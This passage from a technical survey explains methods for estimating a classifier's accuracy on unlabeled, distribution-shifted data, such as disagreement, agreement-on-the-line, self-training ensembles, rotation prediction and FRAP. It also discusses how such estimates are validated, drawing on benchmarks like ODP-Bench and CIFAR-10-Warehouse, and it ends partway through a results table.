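A neural network's initial weights and the order of its training examples are random. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same architecture twice on the same data with different random seeds and counted how often the two networks gave different answers on unlabeled test data. The disagreement rate was close to the error rate. For networks that started from different initial weights and were trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, disagreement averaged 30.7% and error 33.7%.

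This is surprising because errors alone do not determine disagreement. With two classes, two networks disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $b$ of the inputs, then

$$\text{disagreement} = e_1 + e_2 - 2b .$$

Two networks with 20% error each would disagree on no inputs if they made the same mistakes and on 40% if they shared none. Their disagreement rate equals their error rate only if they share exactly half of their mistakes.

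Jiang and colleagues explain the match by the calibration of the whole ensemble of possible training runs. Let $\tilde h_k(x)$ be the share of runs that assign input $x$ to class $k$. The ensemble is class-wise calibrated if, for every class $k$ and every share $q$,

$$P\big(Y=k \mid \tilde h_k(X)=q\big) = q .$$

For example, among patches that 80% of the runs call tumour, 80% must be tumours. Two runs picked at random disagree on such a patch with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=32\%$. On average, a single run is wrong on 20% of the tumours and 80% of the normal patches, so its error is also $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=32\%$. If 80% is replaced by any other fraction $q$, disagreement and error are both $2q(1-q)$, so their expected values are equal over the whole test set. But if only 60% of the patches in the example were tumours, the error would be 44%, while disagreement would still be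 32%.

Jiang and colleagues also proved that the gap between expected disagreement and expected error is at most the ensemble's calibration error, summed over classes. In the CIFAR-10 example, this limit was 9.8 points and the actual gap was 3.0. The identity holds for the average over training runs, not for one particular classifier. Two networks share one disagreement rate, which cannot equal both error rates when their accuracies differ, and on Camelyon17 the accuracies can differ by several points.

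Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because the ensemble must be calibrated on the new data, and checking this takes labels that would give the error directly. The published version of Jiang and colleagues' paper includes the same caveat. Kirsch and Gal also show that expected disagreement is the error predicted from the ensemble's own probabilities, the average of $1-\sum_k \tilde h_k(x)^2$. The same identity holds for the probabilities of a single calibrated network, so the second run is another way of measuring confidence.

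To test whether calibration holds under a shift, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and ran them on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both datasets it worsened as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement may therefore be a useful label-free score, but like the others it needs a fitted line.

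The evidence under distribution shift is mixed. On the four styles of PACS, Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement roughly matched error for pretrained networks, except on shifts from photographs to cartoons or sketches and from sketches to photographs. When Li and colleagues introduced FRAP, a method that uses a large pretrained model, in 2026, they also tested the disagreement rate as a direct estimate of error. Its MAE over 18 settings was 14.9 points, the highest of the nine existing methods they tested. Its error was 25 points on the shifts of MNIST but 7.0 points on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, where it was the lowest of the nine.

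### Agreement-on-the-line

Earlier work had found that, on many shifts, the source accuracies and shifted accuracies of different models lie on a straight line after a probit transformation. This line could be used to estimate any model's shifted accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it takes labels from the shifted data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that, for neural networks, when the accuracies lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Since measuring agreement doesn't require labels, the agreement line can be fitted without them and used in place of the accuracy line.

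This line has one point for each pair of networks, and its slope depends on the test set, whereas a line fitted on calibration shifts has one point for each dataset, and its slope depends on the classifier. The method therefore uses several networks instead of several labeled datasets. Its simpler version, ALine-S, has four steps.

1. Collect at least three networks trained on the source data, including the classifier of interest, and measure their accuracy on labeled source data.
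2. For each pair, compute the rate of agreement on source data and on the unlabeled test set.
3. Apply the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ to all the agreement rates and fit a line that predicts test agreement from source agreement.
4. Put the classifier's source accuracy through the same line.

Suppose that three tumour classifiers agree as follows.

| Pair | Agreement on source data (%) | Agreement at the new hospital (%) |
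|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 95 | 79.3 |
| 1 and 3 | 92 | 73.4 |
| 2 and 3 | 90 | 70.0 |

The probits of 95% and 79.3% are 1.64 and 0.82, and the line through the three pairs has a slope of about 0.8 and an intercept of about −0.5. If classifier 1 has a source accuracy of 96%, whose probit is 1.75, the estimate at the new hospital is

$$\Phi(0.8\times1.75-0.5)=\Phi(0.90)=82\% .$$

ALine-S uses the classifier's own agreement rates only to fit the line. A second version, ALine-D, uses them directly. Write $v_h$ for the probit of network $h$'s source accuracy and $u_h$ for the unknown probit of its test accuracy. Each pair then gives one equation:

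$$\frac{u_h+u_{h'}}{2}=\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_T)+a\left(\frac{v_h+v_{h'}}{2}-\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_S)\right),$$

where $a$ is the fitted slope. Three networks give three equations for three unknowns, which is why the method needs at least three. In the example both versions give 82%, because the pairs lie on the line. If a pair agreed more often at the new hospital than the line predicts, ALine-D would raise the combined estimate for those two networks.

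Baek and colleagues tested at least 150 networks on most shifts and 50 on ImageNetV2, a newly collected ImageNet test set. The table gives the $R^2$ of the two lines and the MAE in points.

| Test set | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement | ALine-S | ALine-D | Disagreement used as error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 5.42 |
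| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.08 | 2.06 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.97 | 1.32 | 2.57 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.44 | 1.30 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 8.31 | 5.47 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife camera images | 0.738 | 0.424 | 6.01 | 4.95 | 7.35 |

The pattern fails on Camelyon17 and on the wildlife images, where neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely. Checking the fit of the agreement line requires no labels, and a poor fit is a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. ALine-D was still the best method on Camelyon17, where ATC was off by 11.9 points. On the wildlife images, average confidence, with an error of 4.5 points, was slightly better than ALine-D.

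The estimates can also be wrong when both lines fit well. On CIFAR-10.2 both lines fitted almost perfectly, but their slopes were 0.77 and 0.84, and the estimates were off by about 4 points. The link between the two lines has been observed but not proved. If a hospital changed its definition of a tumour, accuracy would change but every agreement rate would stay the same. The link also failed for random forests, support vector machines and other classical models in a test on foggy CIFAR-10 images. Their accuracies were on the same line as the networks' accuracies, but their agreement rates followed different lines.

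Each error in the table is an average over many networks on one test set, so it is little evidence of how well a method works for one classifier on many datasets. Baek and colleagues also ran one test of that kind, using 29 other networks to estimate a single ResNet-18's accuracy on every CIFAR-10 corruption. The estimates had an $R^2$ of 0.974 with true accuracy.

The extra networks can come from the classifier's own training. Baek and colleagues saved a copy of one network every few epochs (passes through the training data) and compared the copies with each other. ALine-D estimated the copies' accuracy to within 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. These errors were larger than with independently trained networks, but this version needs no additional training if saved copies already exist.

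### Self-training ensembles

Networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, which lowers their disagreement. In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) therefore train new networks, called check models, to disagree with the classifier where it is probably wrong.

1. Train several check models on the labeled source data.
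2. Mark every test input on which the majority of the check models contradicts the classifier.
3. Give each marked input the majority's answer as a provisional label, and train the check models again on the source data and, with a small weight, the marked inputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and report the share of unmarked inputs as the accuracy.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 30 of 100 patches, and the check models' predictions at first differ from its predictions only on 12 of those 30. The initial accuracy estimate is 88%. If training the check models on those 12 patches makes their predictions differ on more of the classifier's mistakes, the estimate falls toward the true 70%.

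Chen and colleagues proved that the estimate is close to the true accuracy under certain conditions on the check models. The check models must be right wherever the classifier is right and must keep disagreeing with it on the marked inputs. On the classifier's remaining errors, they must either be right or disagree with each other. These conditions do not directly restrict the shift, but confirming them requires test labels. In one experiment, a classifier trained on MNIST was tested on digits with coloured backgrounds, and the check models were wrong on at most 3.4% of the inputs it got right.

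Chen and colleagues tested two versions on 59 pairs of training and test sets, one using networks with different random initial weights and the other using domain-adversarial training. They compared both with average confidence and with proxy risk, an earlier method that trains a check model to disagree with the classifier as much as possible. The table gives the average error in points for ordinary classifiers. The last row weights each group by its number of pairs.

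| Test data (pairs) | Average confidence | Proxy risk | Ensemble, random weights | Ensemble, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (12) | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office objects (6) | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (19) | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Wildlife camera images (10) | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews (12) | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| All 59 | 32.6 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 2.4 |

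The domain-adversarial version did best except on the wildlife images, whose class frequencies differ from those of the training data. When the frequencies differ, training the network to represent the two datasets similarly aligns the wrong classes with each other. Chen and colleagues conclude that choosing the right version takes some prior knowledge of the data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the choice changed the error from 14.9 points with random weights to 2.2 with domain-adversarial training.

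The method also flags the inputs that it predicts the classifier got wrong, but it can do this poorly even when its accuracy estimate is close. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its F1 score for finding errors was 87%. On Amazon reviews, the F1 score was only 43%, although the accuracy estimate was off by 1.8 points. The method must have flagged about the right number of reviews but often the wrong ones.

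### Predicting how an image was rotated

A second task can replace a second model if its correct answers are known without human labeling. In *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021) trained networks both to classify images and to predict whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The two tasks share every layer except the last. On an unlabeled test set, one rotates each image all four ways and measures how often the network predicts the rotation correctly. A shift that makes the shared features less useful should lower accuracy on both tasks.

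Across 500 altered copies of a labeled dataset, rotation accuracy and classification accuracy had a correlation of 0.977 on CIFAR-10 and 0.883 on COCO photographs. Rotation accuracy can be measured without labels, so Deng and colleagues fitted a line on the altered datasets to predict classification accuracy from it. The line became stable with about 200 altered datasets. The table compares its estimates with true accuracy on natural test sets, in percent.

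| | SVHN | USPS | CIFAR-10.1 | Caltech | PASCAL | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 23.1 | 65.5 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.8 |
| Estimate | 24.8 | 53.1 | 91.9 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 91.0 |

The Caltech estimate was off by 2 points, while the line Deng and Zheng had fitted to the Fréchet distance was off by 14. A rotation task measures something like difficulty, so the network can do well on easy images even if they look unlike the training data. The CIFAR-10.1 result is less impressive than it looks, because the estimate captured less than half of the 6.6-point drop from the network's 94.8% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

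The method requires training the classifier with the rotation task, so it can't be used on a classifier that is already fixed. In the CIFAR-10 tests, adding the rotation task did not lower classification accuracy, but adding jigsaw puzzles, another task whose labels can be generated automatically, lowered it by about 2 points. The linear rotation predictor that Guillory and colleagues tested doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it did worse than plain average confidence on natural shifts.

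Deng and colleagues note that the method fails for objects such as balls, whose rotation even people can't judge. Lymph-node patches have no upright position either, so the method would not suit the images from the five hospitals.

### A foundation model as an outside reference

FRAP, which Li and colleagues published in June 2026, builds a substitute for the missing labels using a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data and usable for many tasks. The foundation model is CLIP or the similar SigLIP, and neither needs further training.

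1. Compare each test image with the class names to get CLIP's similarity to each class.
2. Divide the similarities by a temperature and apply softmax. Choose the temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities on the test set as close as possible to the classifier's, because the raw similarities give nearly equal probabilities to all classes.
3. Average the classifier's probabilities $p$ and CLIP's probabilities $c$, giving more weight to the more confident model: $r = wp+(1-w)c$, with $w=\max p/(\max p+\max c)$.
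4. Compute the score $s=\sum_j p_j r_j$, which is high when the classifier is confident and the combined reference agrees.
5. Set a threshold on source validation data as in ATC, and report the share of test inputs above it.

At hospital F, the classifier might give a new kind of tumour a 98% probability of being normal. If CLIP gives it a 60% probability of being a tumour, the weight $w$ is 0.62 and the score is 0.75. If CLIP also gives it a 98% probability of being normal, the score is 0.96. A threshold of 0.8 would count the patch as an error in the first case and as correct in the second, so FRAP cannot detect a mistake that both models make confidently. The combined reference is also never an independent check, because it includes the classifier's own answer and gives it more weight when the classifier is more confident.

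With CLIP as the reference, FRAP had a slightly lower overall error than thresholded confidence optimal transport, 6.53 points against 6.72. That advantage came entirely from the four settings with CIFAR images, one of which is not a shift, because Li and colleagues used the standard CIFAR-100 test set as its natural shift. On the other 14 settings, FRAP's error averaged 6.9 points and the older method's averaged 5.2. On the shifts of MNIST, FRAP was off by 12.4 points, while average confidence was off by 2.0.

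An outside model is most useful when the classifier is tested on data that the outside model already classifies well. On the new subgroups of BREEDS, which consist of ordinary ImageNet categories, FRAP had an average error of 5.9 points and ATC with negative entropy 8.5. Simply treating CLIP's predictions as the correct labels reduced the error to 2.8 points. On satellite images, which CLIP evidently classifies badly, the same method was off by 40.9 points. FRAP's error there was only 3.4 points, so combining the two models protects against a poor outside model.

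Li and colleagues also replaced CLIP with random probabilities. The average error rose only to 8.1 points, close to ATC's 8.5. FRAP therefore gets much of its accuracy from the classifier's own confidence and the threshold, and CLIP lowers the error by about 1.6 points. With SigLIP as the reference, the fitted temperature gave an error of 7.3 points, but a fixed temperature gave 5.7, the lowest average in the comparison. Li and colleagues do not settle how to choose a reference model, and they did not compare FRAP with agreement-on-the-line, self-training ensembles or rotation prediction.

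### What each method costs for one fixed classifier

All five methods need more than the classifier and the unlabeled images, but they differ in when the work arises.

| Method | Extra resource | Work for each classifier | Work for each new test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Training data and training procedure | Train one more network | Run both networks |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Labeled source data and at least two more networks or saved copies | Train the networks, unless copies exist | Run all networks, fit one line |
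| Self-training ensemble | Labeled training data | None | Train check models in about five rounds |
| Rotation prediction | Labeled calibration shifts, usually synthetic | Retrain with the rotation task and fit a line | Classify four rotations of each image |
| FRAP | Foundation model and labeled source validation data | None | Run both models, fit one temperature |

FRAP is the practical choice for a group that has only the finished classifier and a labeled validation set, if a foundation model covers the subject. A group that still has the training data can use agreement-on-the-line, and the extra networks can have different architectures. Self-training takes the most work for many datasets, because five hospitals would need five rounds of training, each with access to both the source data and that hospital's images.

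Lee, Woo and colleagues argue in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (2023) that training several networks in advance is impractical when people deploy only one, and that confidentiality often prevents access to the source data. Their method adapts a copy of the classifier to the unlabeled test images without source data and measures how often the original and the copy disagree. To allow for mistakes in the copy, it also alters each image slightly in the way that most changes the copy's answer.

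Lee and colleagues start from an inequality that holds for any second model:

$$\text{classifier's error} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with the copy} + \text{copy's error}.$$

A preliminary test used provisional labels derived from the classifier's own features instead of an adapted copy. For 192 networks trained on product photographs, the rate of disagreement with these labels differed from the true error by an average of 3.1 points on held-out product images, and by up to 9.4 points on images from two kinds of camera. Disagreement can be computed exactly from unlabeled images, but the copy's error is unknown, like the classifier's.

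## How estimates are validated

To validate an estimator, researchers hide the labels of several labeled datasets, estimate the classifier's accuracy on each, and compare the estimates with the true accuracies. Many studies only measure how closely their scores correlate with accuracy, without converting the scores into accuracy estimates. Studies that do convert them can still reach different conclusions about the same method, because the results depend on the measure and the datasets used.

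### What each measure misses

$R^2$ does not show whether accuracy rises or falls with a score. Yu and colleagues found that, among networks tested on the paintings in PACS, meta-distribution energy had an $R^2$ of 0.881 with accuracy but a rank correlation of −0.911, so networks with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

A reversed correlation is harmless if it is consistent, because the fitted line then has a negative slope. The sign was not stable for meta-distribution energy, whose rank correlation was −0.888 on a set of cell images and 0.535 on a set of chest X-rays. A line fitted on one would therefore slope the wrong way for the other.

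Outliers can also inflate $R^2$. On the ordinary photographs of Office-Home, the MaNo score had an $R^2$ of 0.912 but a rank correlation of only 0.475, because a few networks had accuracies below 40%, far from the rest. For example, suppose four hospitals have average confidences of 90%, 91%, 92% and 93% and accuracies of 83%, 81%, 82% and 80%, and a fifth has a confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 40%. Across all five, $R^2$ is 0.98 and $\rho$ is 0.1. Without the fifth hospital, $\rho$ is −0.8.

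Conversely, $R^2$ can be low while $\rho$ is high if accuracy rises with the score along a curve. On the product photographs of Office-Home, the dispersion score, which measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in feature space, had an $R^2$ of 0.475 and a $\rho$ of 0.793. Yu and colleagues chose $\rho$ as their main measure because of such cases.

But $\rho$ does not reflect bias, as the five hospitals on a perfect line showed. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking also lowers $\rho$ by the same amount whether their accuracies differ by 0.2 points or 20. And a low overall $\rho$ can hide a good ordering in the part of the range that matters. MaNo ordered most of the ImageNet networks poorly on ImageNet-A, where nearly all of them do badly, but its $\rho$ was 0.927 among the tenth of the networks with the highest scores.

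With few test sets, a high $\rho$ is also weak evidence. Five datasets can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of these give a $\rho$ of 0.7 or more. A score unrelated to accuracy would therefore reach 0.7 about 12% of the time.

The MAE is in accuracy points, the unit a hospital needs, but it depends heavily on which shifts the test includes. In the 2026 comparison that introduced FRAP, Li and colleagues average over 18 settings, eight of them from BREEDS. The table groups the settings by kind of data and adds an average that weights the five groups equally.

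| Method | CIFAR (4 settings) | ImageNet (4) | BREEDS (8) | Digits (1) | Satellite images (1) | Mean of 18 settings | Mean of 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 15.0 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 12.3 | 8.9 |
| ATC, negative entropy | 14.9 | 4.1 | 7.5 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 11.6 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Thresholded confidence optimal transport | 12.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
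| FRAP | 5.2 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

Four of the five methods are the best on at least one kind of data. Thresholded confidence optimal transport is 0.2 points behind FRAP when every setting counts equally and 1.6 points behind when every group does. Neither weighting is right in general, since a hospital, for example, would want a test made up of distribution shifts like its own.

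The MAE also counts an estimate that is 5 points too high the same as one that is 5 points too low, although an overestimate is more dangerous for a tumour classifier. Mishra and Liu therefore also report each method's coverage and its MAE on only those shifts where it overestimated accuracy.

Finally, an MAE is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the true accuracies of all the test sets lie between 78% and 82%, always guessing 80% gives an MAE of at most 2 points without looking at the data.

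### The probit scale

Deng and colleagues computed their very high $R^2$ values after converting both score and accuracy to a probit scale. The probit of a proportion $a$ is $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the value below which a proportion $a$ of a standard normal distribution lies. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%, and it grows without limit as $a$ approaches 100%.

Percentages cannot go above 100, so a relation between two of them often bends near the top. The probit scale removes that boundary by stretching the ends, which can straighten the relation. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is 0.27 units, slightly more than the 0.25 units from 50% to 60%.

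The same misfit on the probit scale can correspond to different errors in accuracy points. If a dataset lies 0.1 units from the fitted line, the accuracy estimate is off by 4 points when accuracy is near 50% and by 0.3 points when it is near 99%. An $R^2$ on the probit scale is not comparable with one in percentage points, and computing the MAE requires converting every estimate back to accuracy. The probit transform is also undefined for scores outside the range from 0 to 1, such as energy, unless they are rescaled.

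### Similar shifts in fitting and testing

Leave-one-out validation is a common way to test a fitted line. It fits the line on all the labeled datasets except one, estimates accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The measured error is too low if any of the datasets used for fitting closely resemble the one left out.

Leaving out one batch at a time can understate the error at a new hospital. At hospital F, the classifier had a confidence of 85% but an accuracy of 40%. Suppose F's patches come in three batches, all with that confidence and accuracy. If one batch is left out, the other two stay in the fit with hospitals A to E, and the line predicts 61%, 21 points too high. If all three are left out, the line predicts 70%, 30 points too high. A new hospital has no labeled batches to include in the fit, so 30 points is the error to expect.

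Guillory and colleagues guarded against this by keeping similar shifts in one group and testing on another. A less obvious leak is that their discriminator could memorise its training images, which would exaggerate the difference between the datasets. They therefore trained it on 40% of the images, tuned it on 10%, and tested it on the remaining half.

Datasets can share images as well as kinds of shift. For example, a line fitted on some ImageNet-C corruptions and tested on others uses the same photographs both times. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026), a study of labeled robustness tests, avoids this overlap by dividing the images of each class into development and evaluation images and setting its acceptance thresholds using only the development images.

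### Ninety-five test sets from one set of photographs

A plot of ImageNet-C has 95 points, one for each of 19 corruptions at five severities. The points are not independent tests because they all come from the same 50,000 photographs.

Within one corruption, almost any reasonable score follows accuracy across the five severities. As fog thickens, for example, the classifier becomes less confident and makes more mistakes. It is harder to establish whether the same line relates score to accuracy for both fog and blur, and there are only 19 corruptions to test this on.

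Suppose a method's errors at the five severities of one corruption had a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The 95 sets would then be about as informative about the method's average error as

$$\frac{95}{1+4\times0.8}\approx 23$$

independent sets. Even that may be too many, since the corruptions include four kinds of noise and several kinds of blur. In the results of Guillory and colleagues, difference of confidences with a line fitted on other corruptions gave better estimates than plain average confidence on six of eight held-out corruptions and worse ones on the other two. Those two were defocus blur and Gaussian blur, so they look like one failure that appears twice.

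An uncertainty interval has to treat corrupted versions of the same example as one example, because counting them separately would make the interval too narrow. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which tests models that take in text, images and sound together, evaluates each original example under up to three random versions of the same corruption. It averages the results for each example, then bootstraps over the originals, resampling them with replacement 1,000 times and taking a 95% interval from the spread of the 1,000 results.

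For ImageNet-C, the equivalent is to draw photographs and keep all 95 copies of each one together. The resulting interval covers the choice of photographs but not of corruptions. Covering both would also require drawing whole corruptions, each with its five severities.

### Sampling error in the true accuracy

The "true" accuracy in these tests is itself a measurement on a limited number of labeled images. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ on a whole population of images, the accuracy on $n$ randomly chosen ones varies around it with a standard deviation of

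$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} .$$

If a classifier's accuracy is 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy on 2,000 images is 0.9 percentage points, so the measured accuracy is typically within about 1.8 points of the accuracy on the population. The standard error is 2.3 points for 300 images and 0.4 for 10,000.

Sampling error limits how small an MAE can meaningfully be. Even an estimator that returned the exact population accuracy would differ from the measured accuracy by 0.7 points on average with 2,000 images, and by 1.8 points with 300. The limit is not strict, because most estimators use the same images that produce the measured accuracy. If a sample contains many easy images, the classifier's confidence and measured accuracy both rise, so the estimate reflects part of the sampling error.

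On the probit scale, the sampling error in measured accuracy is larger at high accuracy. With 2,000 test images, the standard error is 0.03 probit units at 80% accuracy and 0.08 at 99%. Points at the top of a probit plot therefore scatter more, even when the score predicts true accuracy perfectly.

### Many models on each dataset

In October 2025 Yu and colleagues published ODP-Bench, the broadest comparison so far, which covers ten estimation methods, 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The datasets include the usual corruptions of CIFAR and ImageNet, and shifts that earlier studies had seldom used, such as new camera locations, new image backgrounds and groups of people who were rare in the training data. ODP-Bench leaves out methods that require training further models, such as self-training ensembles and rotation prediction.

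A method counted as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between its scores for the different models and the models' true accuracies exceeded 0.7. The table shows a selection of the results. Neighborhood invariance alters each image slightly in several ways and measures how often the predicted class stays the same. The last column gives the number of effective methods out of ten.

| Test set (what changes) | ATC | Nuclear norm | Neighborhood invariance | Agreement-on-the-line | Thresholded confidence optimal transport | Effective methods |
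|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruption) | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.818 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C (corruption) | 0.933 | 0.596 | 0.790 | 0.933 | 0.839 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C (corruption) | 0.617 | 0.553 | 0.530 | 0.740 | 0.839 | 2 |
| NICO++ | 0.970 | 0.797 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.965 | 9 |
| PACS (style) | 0.708 | 0.769 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.636 | 5 |
| DomainNet (style) | 0.841 | 0.563 | 0.235 | 0.433 | 0.874 | 2 |
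| CINIC-10 (data collection) | 0.706 | 0.318 | 0.867 | 0.794 | 0.728 | 4 |
| Wildlife images (camera location) | 0.669 | 0.103 | 0.540 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (hospital) | 0.296 | 0.632 | −0.513 | −0.637 | 0.668 | 2 |
| Waterbirds (subpopulation) | 0.219 | 0.449 | −0.194 | 0.473 | −0.883 | 1 |
| CelebA (subpopulation) | 0.392 | 0.498 | 0.027 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0 |
| CheXpert (subpopulation) | 0.052 | 0.327 | −0.786 | −0.530 | −0.853 | 1 |

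Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods do better on synthetic corruptions than on natural shifts, with some exceptions, and a count over all 29 datasets supports this. On the four corrupted datasets, 24 of 40 results exceed 0.7, compared with 78 of 248 on the other 25. The exceptions include NICO++, a natural shift on which nine methods were effective, and TinyImageNet-C, a synthetic one on which only two were. Yu and colleagues explain the NICO++ result by arguing that a new background changes the images but not what the labels mean, so the shift is mostly covariate shift.

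Agreement-on-the-line was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19, thresholded confidence optimal transport on 18, and neighborhood invariance on 15 of the 27 it was run on. The other six methods were each effective on seven datasets or fewer. Meta-distribution energy was effective on none, but only because a strong negative correlation does not count as effective. Its correlation on CIFAR-10-C was −0.832, and excluding it raises the methods' average correlation on that dataset from 0.746 to 0.921.

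Results were worst on the three subpopulation datasets, whose test sets contain only the subgroup the models handle worst. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, most blond people in the training images are women, and the test images all show blond men. Networks trained on these images learn to associate blond hair with women and tend to classify blond men with high confidence as not blond.

Methods that use class frequencies have a further problem there, because every test image is labeled "blond". If 15% of the source images showed blond people, a network that confidently answered "blond" every time would be 100% accurate, but confidence optimal transport would estimate its error at 85%. The estimate gets worse as the network improves, which fits the strongly negative correlations in the table. Yu and colleagues note that the method assumes class frequencies change only slightly.

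To find out whether any subgroup would cause such failures, they split PACS by category and ranked the models on each of the seven categories. They used the five methods that do not need a variety of classes: ATC, difference of confidences, neighborhood invariance, MaNo and agreement-on-the-line. The methods' average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, about the same as their 0.72 on PACS as a whole. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, it was 0.29, 0.28 and −0.50.

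A test set with only one class is therefore not enough to make these five methods fail. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures to spurious correlations, such as the one between blond hair and women. This is the most likely explanation, but the datasets also differ in other ways. The CelebA test set has only 180 images, so the sampling error is 3.7 points at 50% accuracy. Noise of that size would weaken a correlation but would not make it as negative as −0.83.

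### Why the benchmark and the earlier comparison disagree

The nuclear norm has a correlation of 0.596 on ImageNet-C in this benchmark, while in the 2025 comparison by Deng and colleagues its $R^2$ on ImageNet-C was between 0.964 and 0.995 for each of five models. The results differ mainly because Deng and colleagues followed one model at a time across 95 test sets (dataset-centric evaluation), while the benchmark compares 109 models on one test set (model-centric evaluation).

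A score can track one network's accuracy perfectly across test sets and still be useless for comparing networks on a single test set. Suppose one network's accuracy, in percent, is always 100 times its score minus 10, and another's is always 100 times its score minus 30. Each network's score then predicts its accuracy exactly at any number of hospitals. But at a single hospital, the first network might score 0.70 and the second 0.80, which correspond to accuracies of 60% and 50%, so the score would rank the less accurate network higher.

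The two studies also differ in their test data. The benchmark includes only the strongest of ImageNet-C's five severities, to save computation. That makes the task harder, at least for neighborhood invariance, whose correlations fell as severity rose.

The choice of models also matters. Deng and colleagues also ranked models on single test sets, using 180 ImageNet models and 90 vision-language models. The table compares their rank correlations with those of the benchmark, whose 109 networks come from the Torchvision library.

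| Test set | Nuclear norm, 109 networks | Nuclear norm, larger pool | ATC, 109 networks | ATC, larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.260 | 0.939 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| Sketches | 0.500 | 0.975 | 0.961 | 0.981 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.325 | 0.942 | 0.742 | 0.950 |
| ObjectNet | 0.674 | 0.952 | 0.794 | 0.962 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.135 | 0.839 | 0.503 | 0.828 |

Both studies address the model-centric question, but the nuclear norm looks excellent in one and poor in the other. Models are easier to rank when their accuracies cover a wider range, which may explain part of the gap. How the models were trained can also matter. In the benchmark's PACS results, MaNo's correlation rose from 0.489 with standard training to 0.788 with a method designed to make networks more robust.

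Yu and colleagues defend computing correlations across models with different architectures. They note that earlier papers computed correlations only among models that share an architecture and mostly found values above 0.95, while in practice people choose from a varied pool. That argument holds for someone choosing a model, but for a group estimating the accuracy of one fixed tumour classifier at five hospitals, the benchmark's low correlations are only indirect evidence.

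### Many datasets for each model

In *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, Sun, Leng and colleagues (2024) tested one fixed classifier on many real datasets, the same setup as in the hospitals' problem. They collected 180 datasets with the ten CIFAR-10 classes, in three ways.

- For 95 datasets, they searched seven websites, including Google, Bing and Flickr, for the class names and filtered the results by colour, so that one dataset might contain only red objects from Flickr.
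- For 48 datasets, they added the word "cartoon" to the searches on four of these sites.
- For 37 datasets, they had an image generator, Stable Diffusion, produce photographs in given colours, cartoons, or scenes that do not occur in reality.

Manual removal of wrong images left 608,691 images. Most datasets have between 1,000 and 6,000, and the smallest has 300. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points for most datasets and 2.3 for the smallest.

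In one study, the researchers estimated accuracy by fitting a line on 179 datasets and applying it to the remaining one, repeating this for all 180. They also ran the same methods on 188 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of two recreations of it. Because agreement-on-the-line normally compares models on one dataset, they adapted it to a single model on many datasets. The bag of prototypes, like the Fréchet distance, compares the network's features on two datasets. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) in points, averaged over 40 classifiers.

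| Method | Corrupted (188 sets) | Generated (37) | Web searches (95) | Web cartoons (48) | All 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 0.9 confidence | 3.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
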